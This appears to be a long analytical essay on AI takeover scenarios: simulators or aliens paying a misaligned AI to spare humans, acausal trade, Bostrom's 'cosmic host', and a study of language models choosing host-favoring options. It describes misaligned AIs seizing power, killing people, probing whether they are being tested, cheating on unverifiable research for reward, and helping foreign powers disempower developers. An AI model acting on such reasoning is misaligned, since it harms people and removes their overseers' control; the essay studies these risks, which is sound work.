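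Other motives would have the opposite effect. Simulators who study how civilizations handle AGI have a reason to keep the simulation running until AGI arrives, and might end it if the civilization never builds AGI. Others might stop on a fixed date whatever we do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation, that 10% of simulators would end it because we built AGI, and that 5% would end it because we didn't. Building AGI then raises the risk of shutdown by one percentage point. If the 10% and the 5% are swapped, building it lowers the risk by the same amount. Nobody has evidence that favors one version over the other.

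According to a research overview from the Sentience Institute, future simulation technology is likely to both pose catastrophic risks and offer ways to reduce them.

### What happens to the four outcomes

If a simulation ends before anyone leaves the solar system, people in it live out the same years under aligned expansion as under staying home, so simulated copies add roughly the same amount to both scores. They add much less to the scores of extinction and, if the AI kills everyone, misaligned expansion, because people lose some of those years.

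Tomasik estimates that simulations of our stage make up a millionth of future experience, and that each unit of experience in them matters a ten-thousandth as much as an average unit of the future. That puts the simulations' total worth at roughly 10⁻¹⁰ of an aligned expansion of average size, at most. One solar system among 10²¹ stars is worth only 10⁻²¹ of such an expansion, so counting the simulations could raise the score for staying home by a factor of 100 billion.

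Counting the simulated copies matters most where misaligned expansion is nearly worthless and nobody else is within reach. If a misaligned AI does a billionth as much good as an aligned civilization, its expansion is about a trillion times better than staying home when the copies are left out, but could be as little as ten times better when they are included. If future experience matters no more per unit than ours, the copies are worth up to a millionth of aligned expansion, and staying home could be 1,000 times better than the AI's expansion.

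The ranking is harder to change if we have alien neighbors. If aliens and a misaligned AI would both do half as well as an aligned civilization, misaligned expansion scores 0.5 and staying home about 0.35, so adding a millionth to the lower score doesn't change their order. If the AI would do no good, staying home already ranks second.

These calculations assume that someone still runs the simulations. If every civilization like ours chose not to expand into space, none of them would have the computing power to simulate many others, and simulated copies of us would exist only if aliens who did expand ran them.

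Aligned expansion still ranks first for anyone who judges futures by total welfare, though a project aimed at the far future loses much of its advantage over helping people now. Someone who cares only about people alive today might rank the outcomes differently, because those people gain little from distant galaxies and would lose everything if the simulation were shut down. If expansion were likely to provoke a shutdown, not expanding would be better for them, but no one knows whether it is.

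## Whether outside agents could soften a takeover by misaligned AI

An AI that had just taken over Earth might have a reason to leave humans alive if it thought it could be in a simulation run to test it. Other civilizations might also offer it something in return for sparing humans. Misaligned expansion usually counts as a total loss for humanity, so either possibility would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

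### From a threat to an offer

The idea goes back to at least 2007, when Rolf Nelson suggested on an internet message board that humans could deter a rogue AI. If humans succeeded in building a friendly AI, it would later simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and thwart any that turned on humanity. A real rogue AI couldn't be certain it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

Suppose that destroying humanity would raise a real AI's chance of achieving its goals from 98% to 99%, but reduce a simulated AI's chance to zero. The AI should then spare humanity if it sees more than about a 1% chance that it is simulated. An early objection was that the AI could first change itself so that it no longer understood simulators' threats. The threats would then be pointless, so nobody would have a reason to run the simulations.

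In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a related possibility "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it is probably in a simulation might try to please the simulators, even if there aren't any.

David Matolcsi (2024) replaces the threat with a payment in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. His proposal has four steps:

1. If humanity solves alignment and settles space, its descendants simulate many societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over.
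2. When a misaligned AI takes over inside one, the simulators watch what it does.
3. If it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten real planets.
4. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a server to run on.

A misaligned AI in the real world would face the same choice without knowing that it was real. Once it had bound itself not to harm the people on Earth, it could settle the galaxies. As it expanded, it would become more confident that nobody was simulating it, since so large a simulation would be a strange use of resources, but it would still be bound. *Message to Any Future AI* adds that tests might be nested to an unknown depth, so an AI that seemed to have left one test could still be inside another.

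### When sparing humans pays

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a test, *R* the reward for passing, and *c* what sparing humans costs if the world is real. Both *R* and *c* are shares of the resources a civilization could control. An AI that wants as many resources as possible should spare humans if

> *pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is almost the same as *pR* > *c* when *p* is small. If the reward is ten planets and the cost is one, *p* has to exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

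The simulators can raise *p* by running more tests, but they have to pay for each one that an AI passes. Suppose that a share *q* of civilizations solve alignment and each of them runs *N* tests. There are then *qN* tested AIs for every 1 − *q* real takeovers, and the condition becomes

> *NR* > *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

The left side is the total that each successful civilization gives away, so a million rewards of ten planets have the same effect as one reward of ten million planets. As Matolcsi acknowledges, this makes the proposal a form of acausal trade, in which the civilizations that succeed give up planets so that those that fail can survive.

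By sparing Earth, an AI might give up much more than one planet. Turning all of Earth into factories might be the fastest way to start settling space, and every year of delay puts some galaxies out of reach. Allowing for rival civilizations, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would deprive an AI of at most one part in 100 million of its resources. The table shows the smallest total compensation that would make up for this loss, if every civilization could control the same amount of resources.

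| Share of civilizations that solve alignment | If sparing humans costs one planet | If it costs one part in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 planet | 1 part in 100 million |
| One in ten | 9 planets | 9 parts in 100 million |
| One in a million | About a million planets | About 1% of everything |
| One in a billion | About a billion planets | More than everything |

Even a billion planets is a tiny part of a region with 10²¹ stars or more, so whether the AI could accept the trade without losing much depends mostly on how much delay matters to it. Delay might not matter much, because the AI would have to solve its own alignment problem before sending out successors it could no longer control, and it could build its first factories on Mars while it worked on that.

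An AI with resource-satiable values, meaning values that a small share of resources would mostly fulfill, would accept much less. For an AI that wants only to survive, Matolcsi proposes guaranteed survival if it hands power to a human-aligned successor, a 50% chance if it keeps power but spares humans, and at most 25% if it harms them. Suppose such an AI thinks it is equally likely to be in a test, where these odds apply, or in the real world, where it is certain to survive if it keeps power. Its overall chance of survival is then at most 62.5% if it harms humans and 75% if it spares them. If it hands over power, its chance is 99.5%, assuming a human-aligned successor in the real world would protect it with 99% reliability.

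The AI could instead keep the universe and promise to reward its own simulated copies. Matolcsi doesn't know which strategy the AI would prefer, but he thinks it would spare people either way, because it would give up so little by doing so.

### Who would pay?

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that a sound decision theory wouldn't make an AI generous. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when cooperation gets it more paperclips. If humans ask for half the universe and promise to spend 1% of it on paperclips in return, the AI gets 51% of the universe for paperclips by accepting and 100% by refusing. Matolcsi's offer avoids this problem because he asks for very little and the payment comes from worlds where humans won.

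Soares also expected an AI to recognize the real world by how much computing power it contains, for example by seeing the answers to problems that no simulated computer could solve. This is a good objection to simulations built by people today, but it is weaker against simulators with billions of galaxies, who could interfere with a simulated AI's senses or even its reasoning. Matolcsi says they could, if necessary, let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.

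Matolcsi's harder question is whether any humans would survive to offer resources in a trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Matolcsi hopes that humans who solve alignment in some branches will offer resources on behalf of those who fail in others. But someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of solving alignment may be unsure whether humans succeed in nearly all branches or almost none, rather than expecting them to succeed in 20%. If humans succeed in almost none, hardly any will be left to make the trade.

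Soares illustrates this with a case where 75 fifty-fifty quantum events would all have to go differently for humanity to survive. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed. Even if its survivors gave away everything they had, they would struggle to buy one star for each branch that failed.

Matolcsi replies that those rewarding the AI could come from branches that split from ours 200 years ago, as long as their people were enough like us to make the same kind of promise. Soares accepts that more of these branches would survive, but argues that they would also have far more lost civilizations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. The branches whose people care most about us are the ones most like ours, so they have probably failed too.

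In the comments on the post, Matolcsi and another participant raise a problem for anyone who works on AI safety while believing success is that rare. Small quantum events decades ago affected who was born, so if one researcher's career lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a few such events can change humanity's chances by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Soares answered that his figure was much more plausible for branches that split within the last few years than for those that split within the last few decades. He also said that people's reason to act comes from the worlds where survival depends on their choices.

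The difficulty makes the most extreme figure hard to maintain over decades, but it doesn't show that the trade would work. Matolcsi concedes that paying for a year's delay becomes difficult if only one branch in a billion survives, as the last row of the table suggests.

### Why humans, and not gold obelisks?

An AI that took simulators seriously would have to guess what they wanted. Soares asks why the simulators would reward kindness to humans, when they could just as easily reward skill at reaching the AI's own goals, or filling the universe with corkscrews. Other AIs could also make competing offers. For example, an AI in one branch might offer to turn two planets into paperclips if an AI in another branch turned one planet into staples.

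Matolcsi thinks that successful descendants of humans have an unusually strong reason to simulate this moment in history, so an AI would consider them early on. Rival AIs would also find it hard to outbid these descendants. An AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up several to gain the equivalent of one, while some people would gladly give up ten planets to save Earth. This argument is reasonable for rival AIs, but nobody knows what other simulators might want.

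Humanity's descendants may also change their minds about keeping the promise. After a million years of safety, they might see no point in giving up ten planets to save one somewhere else, particularly if they were total utilitarians. One commenter compares a promise made today to a child's vow to spend all of their adult money on comic books. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Because the promise takes such a small share of resources, his proposal needs only a few people to keep it, and the AI needs only to think that they might.

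If an AI wanted planets in order to torture someone, it would be wrong to give it planets for that purpose, and the simulators would have to offer it something else. Matolcsi imagines an AI that loves fox hunting and gets 30 planets instead of 10, on the condition that it hunts only robot foxes that can't feel anything.

The simulated people present a more serious moral problem. If they were conscious, running a million tests to save one real Earth could expose far more people to a takeover than it saved. He would prefer that the simulated people have no experiences or be controlled from outside by willing actors. Otherwise, he would want them to have an afterlife good enough that they were glad to have existed. He insists that a simulated AI should also end up glad to exist, whether or not it cooperated.

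### Aliens who buy humans later

A misaligned AI might preserve humans because it expected to meet someone who wanted them. It could do this without keeping them alive, by scanning their brains as it killed them, storing the scans, and selling them when it reached another civilization's frontier, probably hundreds of millions of years later. Keeping people alive in space could also take relatively little material. A station built from 1,000 cubic kilometers of material would use about a billionth of Earth's volume and provide 125 cubic meters of material for each of eight billion people.

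Soares considers a sale to aliens more likely than a rescue by distant branches of humanity. He conceded part of the argument to Matolcsi in a private discussion while the two were trying to agree on the terms of a bet. He had thought that simulators would waste nearly all their effort on civilizations that never existed, but he came to accept that they could wait until a real civilization in their territory was about to create a misaligned AI, then hide themselves and test that AI.

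But Soares thinks the hiding adds nothing. Aliens who would pay two stars to an AI that gave up one for its makers could buy the makers for one star and give the AI a second. Treating the deal as a purchase also makes the buyers' motives easier to question. Some might buy us because they would want others to do the same for them, and Soares now accepts that the share of such buyers isn't negligible. Others might buy us on a whim, or want to reshape us to suit their tastes, so he expects any future we got this way to be strange rather than nice.

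Matolcsi still wants his descendants to run simulations. Without those simulations, an AI that learned no friendly aliens were within reach would have no reason to keep humans alive.

### Our own effort

Promising to rescue others may be evidence that others will rescue us, as in evidential cooperation. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter save someone and says they would do the same if they were big enough, but who deserves almost no credit for the rescue. Matolcsi thinks the comparison fails if the rescuers are alternate versions of people alive today, whose decisions would be much more closely linked to ours. Even so, someone somewhere must solve alignment before any human can keep such a promise. Soares adds that benevolent outsiders could achieve more with the same resources in places where an aligned AI was already in charge.

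In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They discuss survival scenarios mainly to explain why they think such scenarios are unlikely and why most would still be catastrophes. Matolcsi thinks his argument weighs strongly against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

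They disagree partly about how many civilizations succeed, which nobody can measure. Matolcsi doesn't claim that a takeover would be safe. An AI racing to seize power before a rival might use weapons of mass destruction, because control of the universe is worth far more to it than the planets it would lose for killing people. It might also ignore arguments about simulators, as many shrewd people do. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) adds that humans who survived would still have lost power, and the future beyond Earth would probably be much worse.

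### How AI systems reason about such offers

Whether an AI accepts one of these bargains depends on how it makes decisions. An AI that follows causal decision theory could accept Matolcsi's bargain, because if it is in a simulation, sparing humans causes it to receive the reward. It would refuse an offer of payment from another branch if it was sure it was in the real world, since nothing it did could cause that payment. Matolcsi doubts that the first AI to take over will be an ideal acausal trader, so he wants his descendants to run large numbers of tests instead of only promising a large total payment.

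In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset that tests how language models reason about such choices, with questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, such as games against a copy of oneself. Some questions measure competence and have answers that every decision theorist would accept, while others measure attitudes by asking what one should do where the theories disagree. Attitudes varied a lot between models, but the models that did better on the competence questions tended to favor evidential decision theory.

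If that tendency continues, advanced AIs may be more open to acausal trade than most philosophers are. But the models in that study are old, and a model's answer to a puzzle is weak evidence of what an AI would do with a planet at stake. Models may also have learned their attitudes from the people who write most about these puzzles, many of whom reject causal decision theory.

An AI that responds to distant rewards could be dangerous before any takeover. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, examined this risk in February 2026 for AIs that mainly seek reward. A hostile country could promise to reward such an AI later if it helped to disempower its developers. A misaligned AI that had already taken over could reward AIs that had helped it. Developers could use the same method by promising to judge an AI's past actions once they had superintelligent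 help. Redwood thinks reward-seeking AIs are worryingly likely to respond to distant incentives, and that the available remedies are somewhat unreliable.

So teaching AIs to take simulators seriously might save lives after a takeover, but it could also make a takeover more likely. Soares's rival bidders would then matter well before humans lost control of AI.

### Better and worse misaligned AIs

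Finnveden proposes making AI less spiteful and more willing to compromise, in case alignment fails. Even if outsiders didn't trade with the AI on humans' behalf, they would be better off if it kept agreements and didn't make threats. An AI whose wants were easy to satisfy would also be easier for both them and us to bargain with.

Developers might be able to satisfy such wants before a takeover. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI to a dog in training. A hungry dog works hard for food while the trainer is watching, but its hunger makes it less helpful when it is out of sight or finds a spilled bag of food. Similarly, an AI that wants reward may cheat on research that people can't check. Giving it what it wants may remove its reason to cheat.

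Satiable values don't guarantee restraint. An AI that wanted only to protect its own survival might still take every galaxy within reach as a safety margin, although it would lose little by sparing one planet.

Outcomes can differ greatly even among AIs that would make nothing of value themselves. The table assumes that aliens would use space half as well as an aligned civilization, and that they would recover 70% of any space Earth's AI left free. Aligned expansion scores 1 and extinction scores 0.35.

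| What the misaligned AI does | Score | People on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Takes everything and attacks or threatens its neighbors | Below 0 | Probably dead |
| Takes everything except Earth | Just above 0 | Alive, but without power |
| Takes what little it needs and leaves the rest to aliens | About 0.35 | Alive only if it spares them |
| Keeps a small share and hands power to an aligned successor | Close to 1 | Alive, with their future restored |

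Rescuing only Earth barely changes the total, so misaligned expansion still ranks below extinction in the second row. On a view that favors humans, the outcome in that row is far better than extinction and close to staying home, except that people no longer control their own future.

For someone who counts everyone's welfare, what the AI does with the galaxies and how it treats its neighbors matter much more. But leaving the galaxies to aliens helps only if the aliens would use them well, and the same condition applies to Riché's plan to keep a misaligned AI near the Sun.

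## Bostrom's cosmic host and the duty to be a good newcomer

So far, outsiders have mattered because of what they might do with space or to people on Earth. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom asks whether we might also owe them something. If powerful beings already have rules for how to behave in the cosmos, humanity is about to become a newcomer among them, and any superintelligence we build will be the part of our civilization that matters most to them.

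The paper is a draft, written as an outline of short and mostly hedged claims. As a single argument, it goes roughly like this:

1. A cosmic host probably exists.
2. The host may care what happens in regions it doesn't control, which may include ours.
3. Its members may share norms, as countries share the Geneva Convention.
4. If they do, we have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms.
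5. We therefore have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, one that respects the norms, cooperates with the others and contributes something to them.

### Who the host might be

The claim that a host exists is the best supported of these, because it could be true in several ways. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and doesn't loop back on itself, the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. If we live in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. Some theories in physics imply a vast number of other universes, and some religions teach that there is a god. Humans might also create a member of the host by building superintelligence.

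A simulator could change our world at any time, while civilizations beyond the reachable universe could never physically affect it. Bostrom thinks the observable universe is arguably not even likely to contain another civilization. Someone could therefore be nearly certain that a host exists and still doubt that any of its members will ever come near us.

A host might care about us anyway, out of benevolence or for strategic reasons. For example, one member might want humans to behave in a certain way because another member predicts what humans do and adjusts its own behavior accordingly. A host that could intervene might also choose not to. Bostrom compares such a host to parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would guarantee it. They might refuse to use it out of respect for the child's autonomy, and still hope the child chooses the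 farm.

### From many powers to one set of norms

Powerful beings could exist without agreeing on anything. Bostrom accepts that the host could range from a crowd of rivals to a single mind, and he suggests several ways its members might come to share norms. Civilizations with AI advisers and the ability to redesign their own minds might converge on the same values. Members in contact could develop norms as countries do, and members who never meet might coordinate by modelling each other. Even enemies can favor the same norm, since two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would make them stop.

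Nearly all misaligned AIs might also end up misaligned in the same direction, whoever builds them. A host made up mostly of escaped AIs would then be fairly united, but around a goal that none of their makers chose.

Each route has weaknesses. Neighbors would struggle to check what happens deep inside each other's territory, and acausal coordination works only between agents who reason in similar ways. If the strongest members of the host know their rank, they might also ignore whatever the rest agreed on.

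Doubts about each step add up. Suppose someone is 90% sure a host exists, and gives even odds to each further claim, assuming the earlier ones are true: that the host cares about our region, that its members share norms, and that we could find out what the norms are. They should then be only about 11% confident that all four claims are true, which isn't negligible but is far too low to call them probable.

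### Power and authority

The prudential reason to respect cosmic norms is that the host might treat us better or worse depending on how we behave. Bostrom also offers three moral reasons.

The most ambitious is that cosmic norms, or idealized versions of them, might be part of what morality is. This draws on *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022), a draft that sketches a general theory of ethics in which norms form a hierarchy, with those of a cosmic host near the top. The draft recommends being modest and compliant toward the host, contributing resources to the common good, and perhaps making good cosmic citizenship part of the goal of alignment. It adds that we may want our AI to "cherish its parents". The 2024 paper develops the advice about AI and adds an argument about timing.

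The next reason is that ordinary morality often requires deference. If everyone else in your train compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. Guests should follow the rules of the house, and new immigrants should obey the law, even laws they consider mildly harmful.

The last is that the host may know more about morality than we do. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants, beings who far surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge are probably better at finding them.

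None of this shows that the host's power gives it authority. In the train example, you are the strong one, and the other passengers' wishes count because their comfort matters. Unlike most guests and immigrants, humanity didn't choose to live in its host's cosmos. The examples support giving weight to the interests of the host's members, as we would to anyone's, but not obeying them because they are strong. Superior knowledge wouldn't give the host authority either, since an AI could understand morality perfectly and still care only about paperclips.

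If cosmic norms are part of morality, a host that approved of torturing the weak might make it right. Bostrom can avoid this by appealing to idealized norms. But then the idealization, rather than the host, rules out torture, and we could ask what ideal norms require without knowing whether a host exists.

Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about gods since Plato. Cannon (2024), a religious transhumanist, welcomes the resemblance to religion in *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation*. He argues that the host functions as God even if Bostrom doesn't call it that, and restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". He matches the host's restraint with the Mormon teaching that God gave up power over the world so that people could exercise agency, and he matches Bostrom's comparison of AI developers to parents with the Bible's description of people as children of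 God.

Cannon also argues that superintelligences of similar power will tend to cooperate, and that enough cooperation is practically indistinguishable from compassion. That might protect them from each other, but it might not protect humans, who would be far weaker. An old objection to betting on God also applies to the cosmic host. If one possible host would reward us for expanding and an equally likely one would punish us for it, the two cancel out and give us no guidance.

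### Norms nobody can read

Bostrom accepts that, unless the host contacts us, we can learn what it thinks only by thinking for ourselves. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or a species that evolved differently, would judge our choices. He also suggests keeping our options open until we know more.

The host might give one vote to each civilization or to each unit of energy, or it might give more votes to whoever arrived first. Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on whichever system seems fairest to us, but he has no way of telling which one is in force. He also warns that the host may judge how we reach a decision as well as the decision itself, and that game theory "may be morally suspect". That leaves the advice to cooperate, avoid fights and not demand too much, most of which evidential cooperation and the dangers of war already support.

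Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better at working out the norms and the reasons for obeying them. Its deference to the host could become dangerous to humans. His limiting case is an AI so loyal to the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host didn't want it to exist. Such an AI might also sacrifice human interests if it reached a similar conclusion about us, and nobody could check whether it was right. Anyone who could convince it that they spoke for the host could control it.

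Bostrom doesn't propose handing humanity over, and he says his paper covers only some of the relevant considerations. But human interests need protection that doesn't depend on the AI's theory of what distant beings want.

### What language models make of the host

A 2026 study posted on LessWrong, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, tested whether written instructions could steer language models toward the cosmic host. It follows an earlier analysis of whether the assumptions behind Bostrom's idea are sound.

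The study began with a 37-clause set of principles modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments to every clause. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, they were a Kantian, a consequentialist, a contractualist, a virtue ethicist, a follower of Japan's Kyoto School, and a representative of the host. Merging the amendments produced one constitution that gives the host 10% credence and another that gives it 90%.

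Various models then worked through 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths, with or without a constitution in the prompt. In each scenario, they chose among an option that favored human welfare, one that reduced suffering, and one that followed the host's preferences.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's option 18% of the time, Anthropic's Opus models 3–7%, and OpenAI's GPT models 0–11%. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's share to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it by 15 percentage points. Three Claude models responded to the 90% constitution in different ways:

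| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Host's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | −18 points | +15 points | +4 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | −14 points | +5 points | +10 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 points | No change | +3 points |

Another constitution left out aliens and simulators and kept only the idea of choosing policies that similar agents could all adopt. It moved Gemini 25 points toward the host's option instead of 17, so Gemini may have been responding to the decision theory rather than the talk of aliens. But this constitution also dropped a strict rule about preventing suffering, which had led models to reject the host's option in some scenarios, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

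The samples are small. Most results come from three runs of each scenario, or 90 answers, so the 3-point change in Opus 4.6 amounts to about three answers. AI models also wrote the scenarios, and newer models have since replaced most of the ones tested. We can't infer from these results what a superintelligence would conclude. But the models differed from one another, and their answers depended on how their instructions were worded, which is a little evidence against assuming that capable AIs will all recognize the same reasons to obey a host.

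The models were better at criticizing the idea than defending it. In a long conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy instructed to be slightly more sympathetic to the cosmic host had essentially conceded by about the 24th turn. Opus also pointed out that deferring to aliens is different from deferring to simulators. We might obey aliens to protect ourselves, but learning that we live in a simulation could change what our values refer to.

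### What the host would want from Earth

If the host can't reach our region, its norms probably have very little influence here now. Humans don't know what the norms are, often wouldn't care, and control almost nothing beyond the surface of one planet. A superintelligence could learn the norms and act on them across galaxies. Bostrom therefore suggests that the host may want us to build one, provided it expects our region to be better with a superintelligence than without, since a quarrelsome one might be worse than none.

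Bostrom thinks the host plausibly cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. An AI's cooperativeness may depend on its decision theory and on whether its goals are resource-satiable, meaning that limited resources can largely satisfy them. Human values seem fairly satiable. Most people would prefer one guaranteed galaxy to a 1% chance of 100, although someone who values every galaxy equally would be indifferent.

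If misaligned AIs tend to want more resources than humans do, the host might prefer that we solve alignment. But if such AIs usually share one goal and make up most of the host, they might prefer that we fail, since our AI would then want what they want. Bostrom also thinks it could be technically easier to give an AI satiable goals than to align it fully with what humans want, so developers could build an AI that is acceptable to the host but not fully aligned with us.

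To see how this might change the ranking, let *w* be the importance of the host's approval, on a scale where aligned expansion is worth 1. Suppose the host gives a good citizen +1, a quarrelsome superintelligence −1, and no superintelligence 0. As in earlier comparisons, assume that a misaligned AI makes nothing of value, and that aliens would recover 70% of the space and use it half as well as an aligned civilization would.

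| Outcome | Host ignored | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion, good citizen | 1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Aligned expansion, quarrelsome | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Misaligned expansion, good citizen | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Misaligned expansion, quarrelsome | 0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Staying home without superintelligence | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Extinction without a successor | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

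An aligned civilization that is also a good citizen always ranks first. The order of the other outcomes depends on *w*. A cooperative misaligned AI ranks above extinction if *w* is more than 0.35, and above an aligned civilization that antagonizes the host if *w* is more than 0.5. If *w* is more than 0.65, even extinction ranks above that civilization. The scores are invented, and they leave out the people a misaligned AI might kill.

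For someone 11% confident in the premises, *w* reaches 0.35 only if the host's approval would matter about three times as much as everything aligned expansion could achieve. For anyone who expects the host to treat us much the same whatever we do, *w* is close to zero.

Staying home could score better than it does in the table, because a civilization with a modest superintelligence and one solar system might be a good neighbor. But one that permanently banned superintelligence would give the host no more than an extinct one would. Our failure would matter less to the host if aliens with their own superintelligence were going to settle most of the space anyway.

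### Two six-month pauses

Bostrom doubts that the host would mind if superintelligence were delayed by a few decades, since even a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. For a simulator, delay may save computing power if the simulation stops on a fixed date, but may require more if the simulation runs until superintelligence arrives.

Delay could matter more to the host by raising the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Humanity might go extinct first or stagnate permanently, for example under a regime that used AI censorship and lie detectors to suppress dissent. Bostrom expects new technology to increase both risks.

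He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a lead of about a year works out how to build superintelligence and voluntarily waits while it double-checks its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to impose a global moratorium on running advanced AI models shortly before superintelligence becomes possible. The developer's pause will probably end, because competitors are catching up. The moratorium is more likely to become permanent, because public opposition could harden and the agencies that enforce it could grow stronger while it lasts.

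The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. If the checks found a serious problem, the same competition that limits the developer's pause would make it hard for the developer to extend it. A global moratorium would give everyone time to fix the problem.

From the host's point of view, a pause involves a trade-off. Let *g* be the chance that a superintelligence built now would be a good citizen, *h* the chance if we pause, and *n* the added risk that nobody ever builds one. If a bad citizen is no better or worse than nothing, the host should favor the pause when

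> (1 − *n*)*h* > *g*.

If a pause would raise the chance of a good citizen from 50% to 55%, the pause is worthwhile as long as the risk *n* is below about 9%. If a bad citizen is worse than no citizen, the host should accept a larger risk.

Nobody knows whether *h* is higher than *g*. More time might let researchers solve alignment, but starting earlier, when a new AI would have less spare computing power to use, might make its growth less explosive and easier to manage. It is also unclear whether an AI aligned with humans would suit the host better than a misaligned one. Bostrom calls the effect of timing on an AI's character unclear, so his argument gives the host a reason to dislike pauses that might never end but no general reason to want haste. If the risk of permanent failure stays low, he thinks the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, as long as the resulting AI is friendly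 enough to the host.

### The case from people alive today

Bostrom has since approached timing from the opposite direction. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people and sets aside aliens, simulations and acausal trade as "arcane", though he still thinks they matter. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

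> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

The only options in the model are launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, waiting is sometimes better, but usually for no more than a few years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. In many cases he recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which resembles the voluntary pause in his earlier comparison. He warns again that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

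The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on LessWrong worried that people would quote the paper as general support for moving fast, although it leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. In what appears to be his own reply, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse a view limited to existing people, but that it may be one part of a better view. In his introduction to the forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyze timing from an impersonal perspective too, but might never get to it.

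Both papers raise the concern that a pause might last too long, but for different reasons. The 2026 paper's main reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, so each year of waiting means that more of those alive now will miss the benefits of superintelligence. In the cosmic host paper, Bostrom tentatively judged that the passage of time would matter relatively little to the host.
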